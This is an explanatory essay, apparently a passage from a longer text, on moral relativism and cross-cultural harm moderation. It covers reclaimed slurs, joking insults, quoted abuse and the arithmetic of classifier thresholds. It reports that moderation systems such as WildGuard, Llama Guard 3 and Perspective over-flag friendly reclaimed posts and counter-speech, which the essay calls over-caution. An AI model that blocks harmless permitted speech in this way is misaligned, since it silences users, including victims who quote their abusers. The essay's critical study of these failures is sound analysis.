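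It is harder to decide whether a harm rule should respect differences in factual belief. The anthropologist Richard Shweder and colleagues found that people in the Indian town of Bhubaneswar thought it wrong for a widow to eat fish, while Americans saw this as an arbitrary food custom. Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993), in *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?*, explain that people there believed fish stimulates a woman's sexual appetite, so a widow who ate it would act on her urges and offend her dead husband's spirit. Shweder's critics replied that both groups presumably agree that it is wrong to insult one's spouse. If so, they disagree about whether eating fish has these effects, not about morality.

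A universalist can also sometimes accept different labels for the same message. Someone who tells a widow in Bhubaneswar to eat fish, knowing she believes it is wrong, may be insulting her, while the same words in Boston are ordinary advice about dinner. Her belief changes what the speaker is doing, even if it is false. But a false belief doesn't make a dangerous act safe. If a family believes that beating a child cures epilepsy, a message that recommends beating the child is dangerous everywhere.

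The third kind of difference is in values, such as whether honesty matters more than a grandmother's peace of mind. Only this kind forces a choice between relativism and universalism. A low offensiveness score could reflect any of the three, so an operator who wants to know which one is involved has to ask raters for their reasons.

### Harm, offence and convention

Haidt and colleagues tested whether moral differences remain when people agree that nobody has been hurt. They relied on two older distinctions. The philosopher Joel Feinberg separated harm from offence. Mistreating a corpse, for example, is harmless in a narrow sense because the only interest of other people it violates is their interest in not being offended. The psychologist Elliot Turiel separated moral rules from conventions. Children say that hitting is wrong even where adults allow it, but that not wearing a uniform is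 wrong only at a school that requires one.

The researchers interviewed 360 people in Philadelphia, Porto Alegre in Brazil's wealthy south, and Recife in its poorer northeast. In each city they interviewed 30 adults and 30 children from a richer group, and the same numbers from a poorer one. The richer adults were all university students.

Interviewers read out a story about a girl who hurts a boy by pushing him off a swing and another about a boy who breaks his school's uniform rule. Several others described private acts selected to be offensive but harmless. A woman cuts up an old national flag and cleans her bathroom with it. A son breaks a deathbed promise to visit his mother's grave every week. A family eats its dog after a car kills it. A brother and sister kiss passionately in secret. In a story read only to adults, a man has sex with a dead chicken, then cooks and eats it.

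After each story, the interviewers asked whether anyone was hurt, whether seeing the act would bother the interviewee, and whether someone should stop or punish it. They also described one country where people often do the act and another where they never do, and asked whether either custom was wrong. The table gives the average share of the five offensive stories for which adults answered yes.

| Adults | Would bother me | Should be stopped or punished | Wrong in any country |
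|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia, students | 65% | 19% | 14% |
| Philadelphia, poorer | 73% | 63% | 63% |
| Porto Alegre, students | 44% | 34% | 29% |
| Porto Alegre, poorer | 63% | 57% | 64% |
| Recife, students | 50% | 35% | 26% |
| Recife, poorer | 61% | 63% | 70% |

The Philadelphia students disliked these acts more than the Brazilian students did, but were less inclined to condemn them. Different beliefs about harm don't explain the results, because a gap remained when Haidt and colleagues counted only answers from people who had said that nobody was hurt and that the act would bother them. The Philadelphia students judged the act wrong regardless of country in 10% of these answers, compared with 60% for their poorer neighbours.

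Class mattered more than nationality in most comparisons. Among adults, city at first made no significant difference to either of the last two columns. When the researchers restricted the answers in this way, it made a significant difference only to the last column. Among children, both city and class mattered.

The groups were small, and the researchers recruited them in different ways: on a campus walkway, outside a McDonald's, from a night school, and among the maids and gardeners of Brazilian students. In Philadelphia, all the richer participants were white and all the poorer ones Black, so class and race can't be separated there. But the class gap also appeared in Porto Alegre, where all the participants were white.

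In the uniform story, 60% of all the adults would have stopped or punished the boy, but only 17% thought it wrong for another country to do things differently. People will enforce a rule even when they regard it as local. A knitting forum can ban swearing without calling it harmful, and another forum can allow it. A label like "needs caution" covers both bad manners and serious wrongdoing, so nobody can relax the local rules on manners separately.

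The poorer adults in all three cities, however, judged most of these acts to be wrong, not just unpleasant. A company that removes harmful content but not merely offensive content therefore sides with the students, and it needs a reason for doing so.

### The case for relativism

Harman, in *What Is Moral Relativism?*, describes one form of relativism as the view that "different people, as agents, can be subject to different ultimate moral demands". He argues from the premise that telling someone they ought to do something implies they have a reason that could motivate them. In his view, being rational isn't enough to supply such reasons. People usually have them because they have agreed with others, mostly without saying so, on how to behave.

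Suppose everyone in Grandma's family, including Grandma, has always understood that relatives bear bad news on behalf of the sick. In Harman's theory, a stranger who says "you ought to tell her" is appealing to an agreement the family never made. The theory explains well why criticism from outsiders so often fails. Its weak point is that it ties duty to motivation, since many philosophers think a duty can bind someone who doesn't care about it. Powerful people can also dictate the terms of an agreement, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, and it isn't obvious why the others should then be bound by it.

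David Wong defends a more moderate relativism, in which several moralities can be true but many can't. Wong thinks morality exists to help people cooperate and to help individuals flourish, and human nature limits what can do both. Because people are partly selfish, for example, any workable morality has to include returning good for good. But more than one morality can meet these requirements. Some put family and community first, while others emphasise individual rights. People often share basic values but rank them differently, according to *Natural Moralities*, a review of one of Wong's books in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

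Wong's main evidence is an experience he calls moral ambivalence, in which people disagree with someone but recognise that the other person is being reasonable, and become less sure that their own view is uniquely right. Many people probably feel this way about the letter. Wong's theory would allow different rules for it in different places, but only within the limits that apply to every morality.

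### The case for universal rights

Universalists argue that some interests don't depend on culture. People everywhere have reason to avoid being beaten, locked up or starved, and human rights protect them from such treatment even when their own community approves of it. People wronged by their neighbours need these rights most, and relativists have trouble explaining what those people are entitled to complain about.

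Human rights also have support outside the West. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, notes that scholars have found justifications for them in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. Some people support them because they believe life is sacred, and others because rights have a good record of reducing suffering. But Gabriel adds that the most widely accepted rights, those against being harmed, leave many questions open. For example, they settle what to do about a threat of violence but give little guidance on Grandma's letter.

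Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, looked for shared moral values in anthropologists' accounts of 60 societies. They theorise that morality consists of solutions to problems of cooperation, and so predict that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed goods and respecting property.

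Coders marked whether each of 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms presented any of the seven as good or bad. Of 962 such judgements, 961 were positive. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where one account described open theft as admirable because it showed that the thief wasn't afraid of anyone. Seven other paragraphs about Chuuk presented respect for property as good.

This is good evidence against the idea that moralities vary without limit, but it is weaker than it looks from the count of 961 out of 962. Coders were told to count even a mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval. Both phrases sound approving in English, so some of the agreement may come from the anthropologists' choice of words. The average society also had evidence for only 4.4 of the seven behaviours, and just nine societies had any for dividing disputed goods. The coders' initial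 agreement on that behaviour was poor (a kappa of 0.14), though they resolved their differences by discussion and never disagreed about whether a paragraph was positive or negative.

Several scholars raised broader objections in comments published with the study. The psychologist Paul Bloom argued that morality covers more than cooperation, since people everywhere also care about sex and the treatment of the dead. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban added that some moral norms leave everyone worse off. Wong's objection, that agreement on a list of values doesn't settle what to do when they conflict, matters most for moderation. Curry and colleagues couldn't measure how societies rank the seven values, but they had the impression that some put family before group and others do the reverse.

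Honesty isn't on the list, so the study provides no evidence that people everywhere accept "it is wrong to lie to your family". Some behaviors on the list can also be dangerous. Helping family, for example, includes avenging a relative's death as well as caring for a frail relative. Even if every society approved of revenge, a forum would have good reason to remove a call for it.

### Rules for people who disagree

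The political philosopher John Rawls started from the fact that reasonable people disagree about how to live, and that evidence and argument won't bring them all to one view. Even someone who had found the true morality would have to impose it on others. So Rawls looked for principles that free and equal people could accept for a limited purpose, each for their own reasons, which he called an overlapping consensus. Rawls was writing about states. Gabriel applies the idea to AI and argues that the task is to find fair principles rather than true ones.

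This means a forum's operators only have to decide how to handle messages about hiding the letter when users disagree, not whether hiding it is wrong. A Catholic, a Confucian and an atheist might all accept a rule that removes threats and leaves lawful family decisions to families.

This approach also gives a company a better reason for removing only harmful content. The poorer adults in Recife can believe that the man with the chicken did wrong and still accept that a company shouldn't police private acts that hurt nobody, because it could use the same power against customs of theirs that disgust other people. Some would still refuse, and Rawls's approach has no easy answer for someone who thinks it is a sin to tolerate sin.

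People can also agree on a principle without agreeing on what it means. Gabriel discusses a review of 84 AI ethics documents, written with little input from Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America. The review found convergence on five principles, including fairness and avoiding harm, but substantial disagreement about what they meant. "No harmful content" has the same problem, since nearly everyone can support it but people disagree when they have to label the letter. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) draws on Rawls and Isaiah Berlin, among others, to argue that genuine value conflicts should stay visible. A classifier could do this by reporting that people disagree about a message instead of returning only "needs caution".

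### When the local norm harms someone

Suppose a father writes in a family chat about his adult daughter: "If she marries him, her brothers will make sure she never leaves the house again." An uncle replies, "Good. Our name comes first." Suppose also that most raters from the family's town find the exchange acceptable.

A defender of human rights would call the message harmful whatever the raters think, because it threatens the daughter with imprisonment and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives adults the right to marry with the free consent of both partners. Gabriel also argues that AI may need built-in limits on oppressive practices, even those with wide local support. On Rawls's approach, the daughter must be able to accept the rule as a free and equal person, and she could hardly accept one that lets her family lock her up.

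Wong's relativism leads to the same label, because Wong thinks that a true morality must help individuals flourish and that any adequate morality includes a commitment to peaceful, non-coercive relations with people we disagree with.

This case is harder for Harman's theory. If the father has no reason that could move him to stop, Harman may have to accept that it makes no sense to tell him he ought to. But Harman's argument covers only judgements about what a person ought to do. A harm label is a judgement that the message threatens someone, which is true whatever the father's motives, and outsiders can have their own reasons to protect the person threatened.

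None of this justifies a rule against families taking an interest in whom their children marry. "We don't like him and we won't come to the wedding" may hurt the daughter badly, but her parents are free to stay at home. An aunt who offers to introduce her to a possible husband isn't threatening anyone. The rule of thumb "it is wrong to interfere in a relative's choice of partner" would flag both messages along with the father's, while "it is wrong to threaten a relative over her choice of partner" would flag only the father's. The hardest cases fall in between, as when parents threaten to stop supporting a daughter who has no income. A moderator would need to know whether she has anywhere else to go.

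The father's chat also differs from the one about the letter because Grandma may have asked not to know, but the daughter hasn't asked anyone to lock her up.

### Who speaks for a culture?

The daughter shares her father's culture, so she isn't one of the outsiders who he might say don't understand it. If "our culture accepts this" means that most members accept it, then anyone who challenges the majority is wrong by definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a serious problem for relativists, along with the fact that people belong to several groups at once. The daughter may share a religion with her father, a generation with her friends and a nationality with both, and these groups may disagree about whom she can marry.

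Old and respected authorities within a tradition also disagree. In his comment on the 60-society study, Wong notes that Confucius said a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, while the later Confucian philosopher Xunzi said a son should follow what is right rather than his father. A policy writer who wanted the Confucian view of family loyalty would have to choose between them.

Hiring local raters solves only part of the problem, because the results depend on which locals are hired. A company that hired only students in Recife would have concluded that the city was tolerant of offensive but harmless acts, since the students said only 26% of them would be wrong in any country. Among their poorer neighbours, the figure was 70%.

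When a norm burdens particular people, their views should count for more than the average local view. For the letter, this means asking elderly patients as well as their adult children, who often want different things. For marriage, it means asking young women privately, because some can't safely disagree with their families in public. Some will say they want their parents to find them a husband, and an operator who assumes they can't mean it is overruling them, just as their families might.

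## Teasing, reclaimed slurs and quoted abuse

People who share a culture, and even a family, can mean different things by the same words. Suppose a grandmother beats her granddaughter at cards and wins the last chocolate. The granddaughter writes in the family chat, "You old witch. I hope you choke on it," and her grandmother teases back, "Come here and say that, you little toad." If a grandson who wants the grandmother's house sends her the same two sentences on the day she changes her will, his message is abuse, and she might reasonably be afraid of him. A classifier that receives only the words will give both messages the same label, however the rule "it is wrong to insult your family" is reworded.

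### Joking relationships, ritual insults and mock impoliteness

Many societies have customs for friendly insults. In 1940 the anthropologist A. R. Radcliffe-Brown analysed the "joking relationship", in which custom allows or even requires one person to tease another, who must not take offence. Sometimes both people may tease, and sometimes only one. Such relationships are common where tension is likely, such as between in-laws or clans. In Mali, members of paired clans may insult each other cheerfully on first meeting, and a standard insult is "bean-eater". A classifier applying a policy against mocking people for their descent could easily flag that insult.

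The linguist William Labov studied ritual insults among Black teenagers in Harlem, who competed to insult one another's mothers. Labov argued that players kept the game safe by making the insults obviously untrue. A player answers "Your mother is so old she taught Moses to read" with a better insult. But a boy whose mother does drink will take "Your mother drinks" personally, and will deny it or get angry. The wilder insult can therefore be the safer one, but a classifier that gives stronger words higher scores may rate it as more harmful.

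Mock impoliteness is rudeness that both sides understand as friendly. A drag queen might greet a friend backstage with "Did you choose that wig, or did it attack you?" *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024) explains that many trans and non-binary communities use mock impoliteness to build solidarity and to prepare one another for real hostility.

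*Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?* (Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes, 2021) used Perspective API to score the toxicity of tweets by prominent American drag queens. A significant number of their accounts scored higher than those of white nationalists. This reflects two errors. Perspective wrongly rated banter as toxic, and because it measured rudeness, it could miss white nationalists who argued politely that other races are inferior. Correcting the drag queens' scores would not fix the second error.

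### What a classifier usually lacks

Someone who wanted to label the message about the chocolate correctly would want to know:

- who the speaker is (the granddaughter or the grandson)
- what the two people are to each other, and whether they have traded insults for years
- what came just before, in this case a card game
- the tone, since plain text carries neither a laugh nor a snarl
- how the listener responds, in this case with "you little toad"

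A moderator who knew all this would find the case easy, but many classifiers receive none of it. The earlier turns and the reply are the easiest to supply because the platform already stores them. The prompt in *ModelCitizens* (2025), for example, has fields for the context, the statement and a reply. But a classifier that checks messages before delivery can't use the reply, because Grandma hasn't read the message yet.

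### Do earlier turns help?

Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, tested how much the previous comment affects whether people judge a comment toxic. Two separate groups of crowdworkers judged 250 random comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. One group read only the comment, while the other also read the previous comment and the discussion's title. One editor's comment, "Flaming gays? Or Burn a gay?", looked toxic on its own, but the editor was asking how readers might interpret a flame above a gay pride emblem.

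The label changed for 13 comments, or 5.2%. Nine became toxic with context, and four became harmless. The percentage is low mainly because nearly all the comments were harmless either way. Only 20 comments were toxic according to at least one group, and the two groups disagreed about 13 of those. Some of these changes probably had nothing to do with context, because each group had only three raters per comment.

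Pavlopoulos and colleagues then collected labels for 20,000 comments and trained several classifiers with and without the previous comment. They found no evidence that including the previous comment helped. But only about 1% of the comments were toxic, so the classifiers had few examples from which to learn how context changes a label.

A follow-up, *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021), suggests that such averages can hide a benefit, because adding the previous post may visibly help only on the rare posts whose ratings change a good deal with context. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) cites some experiments in which context raised F1 scores by two to six points and others in which it made no difference or worsened performance. An operator who cares about banter should test a classifier on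 banter, because an average over all posts will mostly reflect posts that need no context.

Relationship history is harder to use than earlier turns in a conversation. In *Words Like Knives*, Shen, Yerukola and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write 5,772 conversations between relatives, partners or friends, each with two alternative histories, one that made a chosen character more sympathetic and one that made the same character look worse. For example, a mother who says "You should spend more time at home with me" may be grieving or may be controlling her daughter.

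The researchers recruited 91 people to judge 120 of these conversations, each with one of the two histories. The unfavourable history made people rate the character about half a standard deviation more problematic as a communicator. It affected their ratings of individual messages less than half as much.

Three language models then rated the same messages, first alone, then with the full conversation, and finally with the history as well. The full conversation improved their match with human ratings. The history had uneven effects:

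| F1 with the unfavourable history | Message only | With conversation | With conversation and history |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41.6 | 43.0 | 45.6 |
| Llama 4 | 43.8 | 52.8 | 37.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42.1 | 45.3 | 37.4 |

In Shen and colleagues' error analysis, Llama 4 and Gemini rated messages as more problematic than people did when the models were given a painful history. This conflicts with the paper's suggestion that the models may have treated that history as an excuse for harmful remarks. Whatever the reason, the experiment shows that a classifier can perform worse when given true and relevant information. The conversations were simulated and newer models may do better, but an operator can't assume so without testing them.

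### Reclaimed slurs and the people who use them

A reclaimed slur is one that members of the targeted group now use to express pride, solidarity or affection. "Queer" is the most familiar example. The speaker's identity can matter more than anything else in the conversation, and sometimes the text reveals it. One of the tweets Dorn and colleagues collected reads, "Dear GOD I wish I had another queer coworker." The word "another" strongly suggests that the writer is queer too.

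Dorn and colleagues turned 109 such tweets, all by people with non-binary pronouns in their profiles, into templates and inserted eight slurs. Six gender-queer raters judged whether each resulting post would be harmful if written by a member of the group and if written by an outsider. Language models did worst on posts that showed signs of being written by a member, with F1 scores of 0.24 or lower. Asking the models to reason step by step about the author's identity helped only a little. The definition of harm probably contributed to the low scores. Most of its clauses apply only to outsiders, so few posts by members could count as harmful, and a modest number of false alarms is enough to lower F1.

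Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, compared three communities. They selected 100 posts for each of three slurs: the n-word, the b-word and the f-word (here the slur for gay men). They recruited 21 raters through organisations for Black people, queer people and women in AI. Members of the community that had reclaimed the word answered questions about each post, including whether the slur was reclaimed, assuming the author belonged to the group. They also judged whether a moderation system should report the post as hate speech if the author was a member, and if the author was an outsider.

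The raters often disagreed. For example, one rater took a joke about women who "want a lemonade moment so bad" as a reference to Beyoncé, and another thought it was nonsense.

The table shows how much the raters agreed on whether a slur was reclaimed (Krippendorff's alpha). It also shows the average gap between Perspective's "identity attack" score and the share of raters who would report the post.

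| Slur | Raters' agreement (alpha) | Perspective's gap if the author is a member | Perspective's gap if the author is an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| b-word | 0.211 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| f-word | 0.096 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| n-word | −0.025 | 0.42 | 0.14 |

For posts containing the n-word, Perspective's scores fit the raters' judgments of posts by outsiders much better than their judgments of posts by Black authors. No post containing the word scored below 0.40. In effect, Perspective scored these posts as if every author were an outsider, though its developers may not have intended this.

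It is just as important that raters from the same community disagreed about which posts were acceptable. For the n-word, they agreed no more than random ratings would. The study had six to nine raters per slur, all recruited through AI networks, so it can't establish what Black, queer or female users in general think. Chance and colleagues say they weren't aiming for a representative sample.

### Eight language models and Perspective on the same posts

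In the audit *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang used these 300 posts to see whether newer systems could replace Perspective. They tested four general-purpose models (GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and WildChat) and four moderation systems (OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard). For each post, they treated the majority label from community members, either "reclaimed" or "derogatory", as the correct answer.

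They measured agreement with the community by Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of posts on which the system and the majority label match, and p_e is the share on which they would match by chance, given how often each uses the two labels. As with Krippendorff's alpha, 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance-level agreement, and a negative number is worse than chance.

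About 59% of the posts were reclaimed, so a system that labelled every post "reclaimed" would be right 59% of the time. Its kappa would be 0, because that is the agreement expected by chance. A system that labelled every post "derogatory" would be right 41% of the time and would also have a kappa of 0.

Across the three slurs, the kappa scores ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. A system that scored 0.30 and used the two labels as often as the community did would match the community's label on about two-thirds of the posts. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation exceeded 59% accuracy, and only after the researchers added definitions to the prompt. Systems built for moderation did no better overall than general-purpose ones.

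WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post and nearly every derogatory one as harmful, so its accuracy was 37%. Llama Guard 3 flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and f-word at high rates, almost always under "Hate". Yet its policy defines hate as content that "demeans or dehumanizes people", which a friendly use of a reclaimed slur doesn't do. Omni-Moderation often gave reclaimed posts high scores for hate or harassment, but gave many derogatory posts with the b-word hate scores near zero.

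The systems agreed least with the members' majority label on the n-word, where nearly every kappa was negative. Chance and Chang conclude that the systems serve Black users worst. That may well be true, but these figures are weak evidence for it, because the members also agreed least with each other about the n-word. When members agree no more than chance would predict, their majority label depends largely on who took part, and even an excellent classifier would struggle to match it. The systems did best on the b-word, where the members also agreed most. The high flagging rates of WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 are more convincing evidence of over-caution.

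The comparison has other limits. WildGuard is designed to check requests to chatbots rather than tweets, so Chance and Chang had to treat its verdict of "harmful request" as "derogatory". They translated the outputs of ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3 similarly. GPT-4o and the small open models in the test are also far behind the best models of late 2026. Of the 300 posts, 141 came from Dynahate, a dataset whose contributors wrote many of the entries to fool hate speech classifiers.

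The 59% figure also doesn't measure how often people use slurs in a reclaimed sense online. *KIT-TIP-NLP at MultiPride* (2026) describes a competition to detect reclaimed slurs in English, Spanish and Italian tweets, where reclaimed uses were far rarer than other uses. It adds that the way people reclaim slurs varies by language and culture, so a classifier tuned on American posts may not work well on posts from elsewhere.

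### Why a definition helped some models and hurt others

Chance and Chang tested whether adding definitions to the prompt would help, as an operator might add them to a written policy. Their second prompt defined reclaimed use as expressing pride, camaraderie or in-group identity, and derogatory use as expressing a low opinion. F1 rose by 0.11 to 0.27 for GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation, Gemma 2 and ShieldGemma, but fell for Llama 3 and WildChat, whose changed labels were more often wrong than right.

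The models' explanations for their labels suggest why the gains were unreliable. After the researchers added the definitions, words such as "identity" and "camaraderie" became prominent in explanations of reclaimed labels. But "reclamatory", another word from the prompt, became the most distinctive word in explanations of why uses of the n-word were *derogatory*. The models repeated the definition whichever label they gave, so they often used its wording to justify a label rather than applying the definition to choose one. This doesn't fully explain why the same text helped Gemma 2 and hurt Llama 3, which is about the same size.

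The second prompt also instructed the models to assume that the author belonged to the group, as the human raters had done, while the first prompt didn't mention the author. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from asking the models the same question as the human raters. The experiment can't separate this from the effect of the definitions.

Chance and Chang added a sentence to ShieldGemma's policy saying that reclaimed language is not a violation. They counted a post as derogatory if the model's estimated probability of a violation was above 0.5. The average probability fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts, but it also fell by 0.06 for derogatory ones, so the rise in F1 from 0.45 to 0.64 may be less impressive than it looks.

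Suppose a friendly post had a probability of 0.58 and a hostile one 0.54. If each fell by the average amount for its type, to 0.45 and 0.48, both would be below the threshold and pass. F1 would improve if enough friendly posts passed, even though more hostile posts passed too. Chance and Chang conclude that the model had not learned to distinguish reclaimed posts any better, despite the larger drop in their probabilities. An operator could get a similar effect by raising the threshold without changing the policy, but either method would let more abuse through.

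### Swapping the group in the same sentence

Another way to study these errors is to change only the group a sentence mentions. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) does this with HateCheck, a set of short test sentences with agreed labels. HateCheck includes 421 templates that are identical for seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. In September 2026, Wang and Song tested four recent models from Chinese companies. Each had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on hateful and harmless sentences) above 95%.

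One of the models, GLM-5.3-Flash, raised false alarms on 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people, compared with at most 3.6% for any other group. But 8 of those 13 false alarms were on sentences with reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes only for some groups. When Wang and Song compared only the templates that all seven groups share, the excess for Black people shrank to 3.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 7.8.

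Much of the apparent gap between groups therefore came from what the test contained. This doesn't help a Black user whose friendly message the model flags, but it does affect the remedy, because a company that thought the model reacted to any mention of Black people would try to fix the wrong problem. Dialect is a separate cause of false alarms, and these templates don't test for it.

The errors on hateful sentences, by contrast, persisted when only the group changed. Hy4 Preview's miss rate was 8.3 percentage points higher for hateful sentences about women than for the same sentences about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash's was 4.4 points higher. Hy4 labelled "I really can't stand women like you" as harmless, explaining it as "personal dislike", but labelled the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. Both "women like you" and "trans people like you" can refer to one person or to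 a whole group, so that ambiguity doesn't explain the different labels.

Adding a definition didn't reliably help here either. When Wang and Song added HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, the gap for women didn't change significantly. The definition doesn't list immigrants, and Hy4's excess miss rate for them rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. Some of its explanations mentioned that immigrants weren't on the list. The test sentences are artificial and in English, so the figures don't show how often such errors occur on a real platform.

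### Quoting abuse to condemn it

Suppose a grandmother posts on a family-support forum: "My grandson wrote 'You old witch. I hope you choke on it.' What should I do?" Her post quotes his message in full, so a word list that catches his message will also catch hers. This is one of the worst false alarms a moderation system can produce, because it silences the person who received the abuse. Counter-speech, which answers or condemns hateful speech, has the same problem whenever it repeats what it opposes.

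MiniMax M3.1 Flash, one of the models Wang and Song tested, wrongly flagged 27 of 173 examples (about 16%) that quoted hate speech to challenge it. The errors were spread evenly across groups. In at least one case, the model identified the quotation and still flagged the text. Its explanation was that the text repeated a derogatory phrase "even though it is presented as a quotation".

Chance and colleagues found a similar error in Perspective. One post strung together several slurs to mock and scold people who use them and pose as free thinkers. Perspective's score for the post was 0.62 higher than the share of raters who would have reported it if a member of the group had written it. Another post used the British slang word for cigarettes, which is also a slur, to say that "smoking 20" at once was insanity. The gap for that post was 0.70.

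A simple policy that exempted all quotations would let anyone publish abuse by putting quotation marks around it. Some people also object when outsiders repeat certain slurs, even in a quotation. In the study by Chance and colleagues, raters seemed more likely to consider the author's identity when a post quoted the n-word, although the result wasn't statistically significant. A better exemption would depend on whether the writer condemns the quoted words. The classifier would then have to interpret the whole post, and Grandma's post asks what to do without ever saying that her grandson was wrong.

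### False identities, hidden bullying and privacy

More context would prevent many of these errors, but people can lie about who they are. If a platform allowed anyone who claimed to be gay to use the f-slur, a troll could gain permission by editing a profile. Dorn and colleagues relied on pronouns in Twitter profiles to find non-binary authors, which is reasonable for research but would be easy to exploit once people knew that a moderation system depended on it. Even a true claim about identity doesn't show that a slur is harmless, since members of a group can use its reclaimed slurs to demean one another.

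Bullies often say they were only joking. A boy whose classmates call him a pig in the group chat every day may reply "lol" because protesting makes it worse. The classmates have known him for years, the insults are an established habit, and he appears to laugh. A classifier that took these facts as signs of friendly teasing would miss the harm because it had more context. In a one-sided joking relationship, custom forbids one person to take offence, so that person's silence doesn't show consent either. Sympathy can also mislead human moderators. In the experiment by Shen and colleagues, participants who sympathised more with a character rated that character's communication as less problematic, so a bully who tells a moving story about their past may get a milder verdict.

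Collecting context also reduces users' privacy. To distinguish a reclaimed slur from an attack, a platform might want to know its users' ethnicity, sexual orientation or gender identity. OpenGlobalRights warns that even a correct guess can hurt people, for example when targeted advertising on a shared computer reveals to a homophobic family that a child is gay. Users who keep their identity secret for safety would have to choose between disclosing it and having their messages flagged.

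To recognise that a grandmother is teasing her granddaughter, a company might have to keep years of the family's private messages and infer from them who is fond of whom. The two of them could reasonably prefer to have their teasing occasionally flagged as abuse.

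## How caution produces false alarms

A classifier that can't tell teasing from abuse will label some messages wrongly, but the people who run it can choose which error it makes more often. Many would rather flag a joke than miss abuse. That preference can be reasonable for each message and still produce several false alarms for every harmful message the classifier catches.

### From costs to a threshold

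Suppose a message is harmful with probability p. A false alarm costs C_false and a missed harm costs C_miss. Flagging the message is a mistake only if it is harmless, so the expected cost of flagging (the average over many similar messages) is (1 − p) × C_false. The expected cost of letting it through is p × C_miss. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_miss

which is the same as

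p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

The right-hand side is the threshold. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) uses the same argument and credits it to the computer scientist Charles Elkan. If both errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, it is 1 / (1 + 9), or 0.1, and if a miss is 99 times as bad, it is 0.01. The formula takes this ratio as an input, so the operator still has to decide how many hidden jokes are as bad as one missed threat.

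A low threshold makes little difference to familiar speech. "Good morning" might score 0.001 and an explicit death threat 0.97, so both get the same label at 0.1 as at 0.5. The threshold matters much more for expressions that are rare in the classifier's training data, such as "bean-eater", a friendly insult that members of paired clans in Mali exchange. Suppose the classifier scores every use of it at 0.12, and that this score is well calibrated, meaning that 12 in 100 uses are abusive. At a threshold of 0.1, the classifier flags all 100, including the 88 that are harmless.

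Flagging all 100 messages is the right decision by the operator's own standards, because it gives a loss of 88 units, while letting them through gives 12 × 9 = 108. But the operator lacks information. A classifier that could take the clans into account might score 11 of the messages at 0.9 and the other 89 at 0.02. At the same threshold, it would flag only those 11, with about one false alarm, and miss about two abusive messages, reducing the loss from 88 to about 17.

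The formula also works only if the scores are real probabilities. *To do or not to do* (2021) points out that ranking cases by likelihood isn't enough. Perspective's scores, for instance, came from a dataset that was half toxic. Even if they were accurate for that dataset, a score of 0.7 would mean only about a 2% chance of toxicity on a site where 1% of comments are toxic. To flag comments there with at least a 10% chance of being toxic, an operator would need a threshold of about 0.92. Calibration can also differ by language. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a single threshold then gives some languages more false alarms and others more missed harms.

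### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose 1% of a million messages are harmful. A classifier that catches 90% of the 10,000 harmful messages and flags 5% of the 990,000 harmless ones produces 9,000 correct flags and 49,500 false alarms. About 85% of its flags are wrong, even though it is right about most messages of both kinds, because there are 99 harmless messages for every harmful one.

The result changes greatly with the share of messages that are harmful:

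| Harmful messages | Correct flags | False alarms | Missed harms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90,000 | 45,000 | 10,000 | 67% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 49,500 | 1,000 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 49,950 | 100 | 2% |

If a miss is as bad as nine false alarms, the classifier is worth using in the middle row. Its weighted errors total 49,500 + 9 × 1,000 = 58,500, compared with 90,000 if nobody flagged anything. In the bottom row they total 50,850, compared with 9,000 with no flagging. With that weighting, an operator should switch the classifier off where harm is that rare, or raise its threshold.

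A false-alarm rate of 5% is realistic. *PGuard* (2026) tested several versions of a new guard model on real, harmless text traffic, and they intercepted between 3.7% and 5.1% of users' messages on average. At 5%, a family that exchanges 20 harmless messages a day would get one false alarm a day.

### Flagging whatever any group finds offensive

An operator can also be too cautious when combining the opinions of different cultures, for example by flagging a message if any group of raters objects to it. If four groups each object to 10% of messages, and their objections are independent, about 66% of messages draw no objection (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), so the operator flags the other 34%. With eight groups, the operator flags 57%.

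Real objections are not independent, because people in most places dislike many of the same insults. The operator would flag 10% if all four groups objected to exactly the same messages, and 40% if no two groups objected to the same message. Under this rule, consulting another group can raise the share of messages flagged but never lower it. An operator who consults more cultures to be fair to them may therefore flag more of everyone's harmless messages.

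Requiring a second group to object would reduce the share from 34% to about 5%, if the groups object independently. But it would also let through a slur that only the people it targets recognise, and catching such slurs is the best reason for the any-objection rule.

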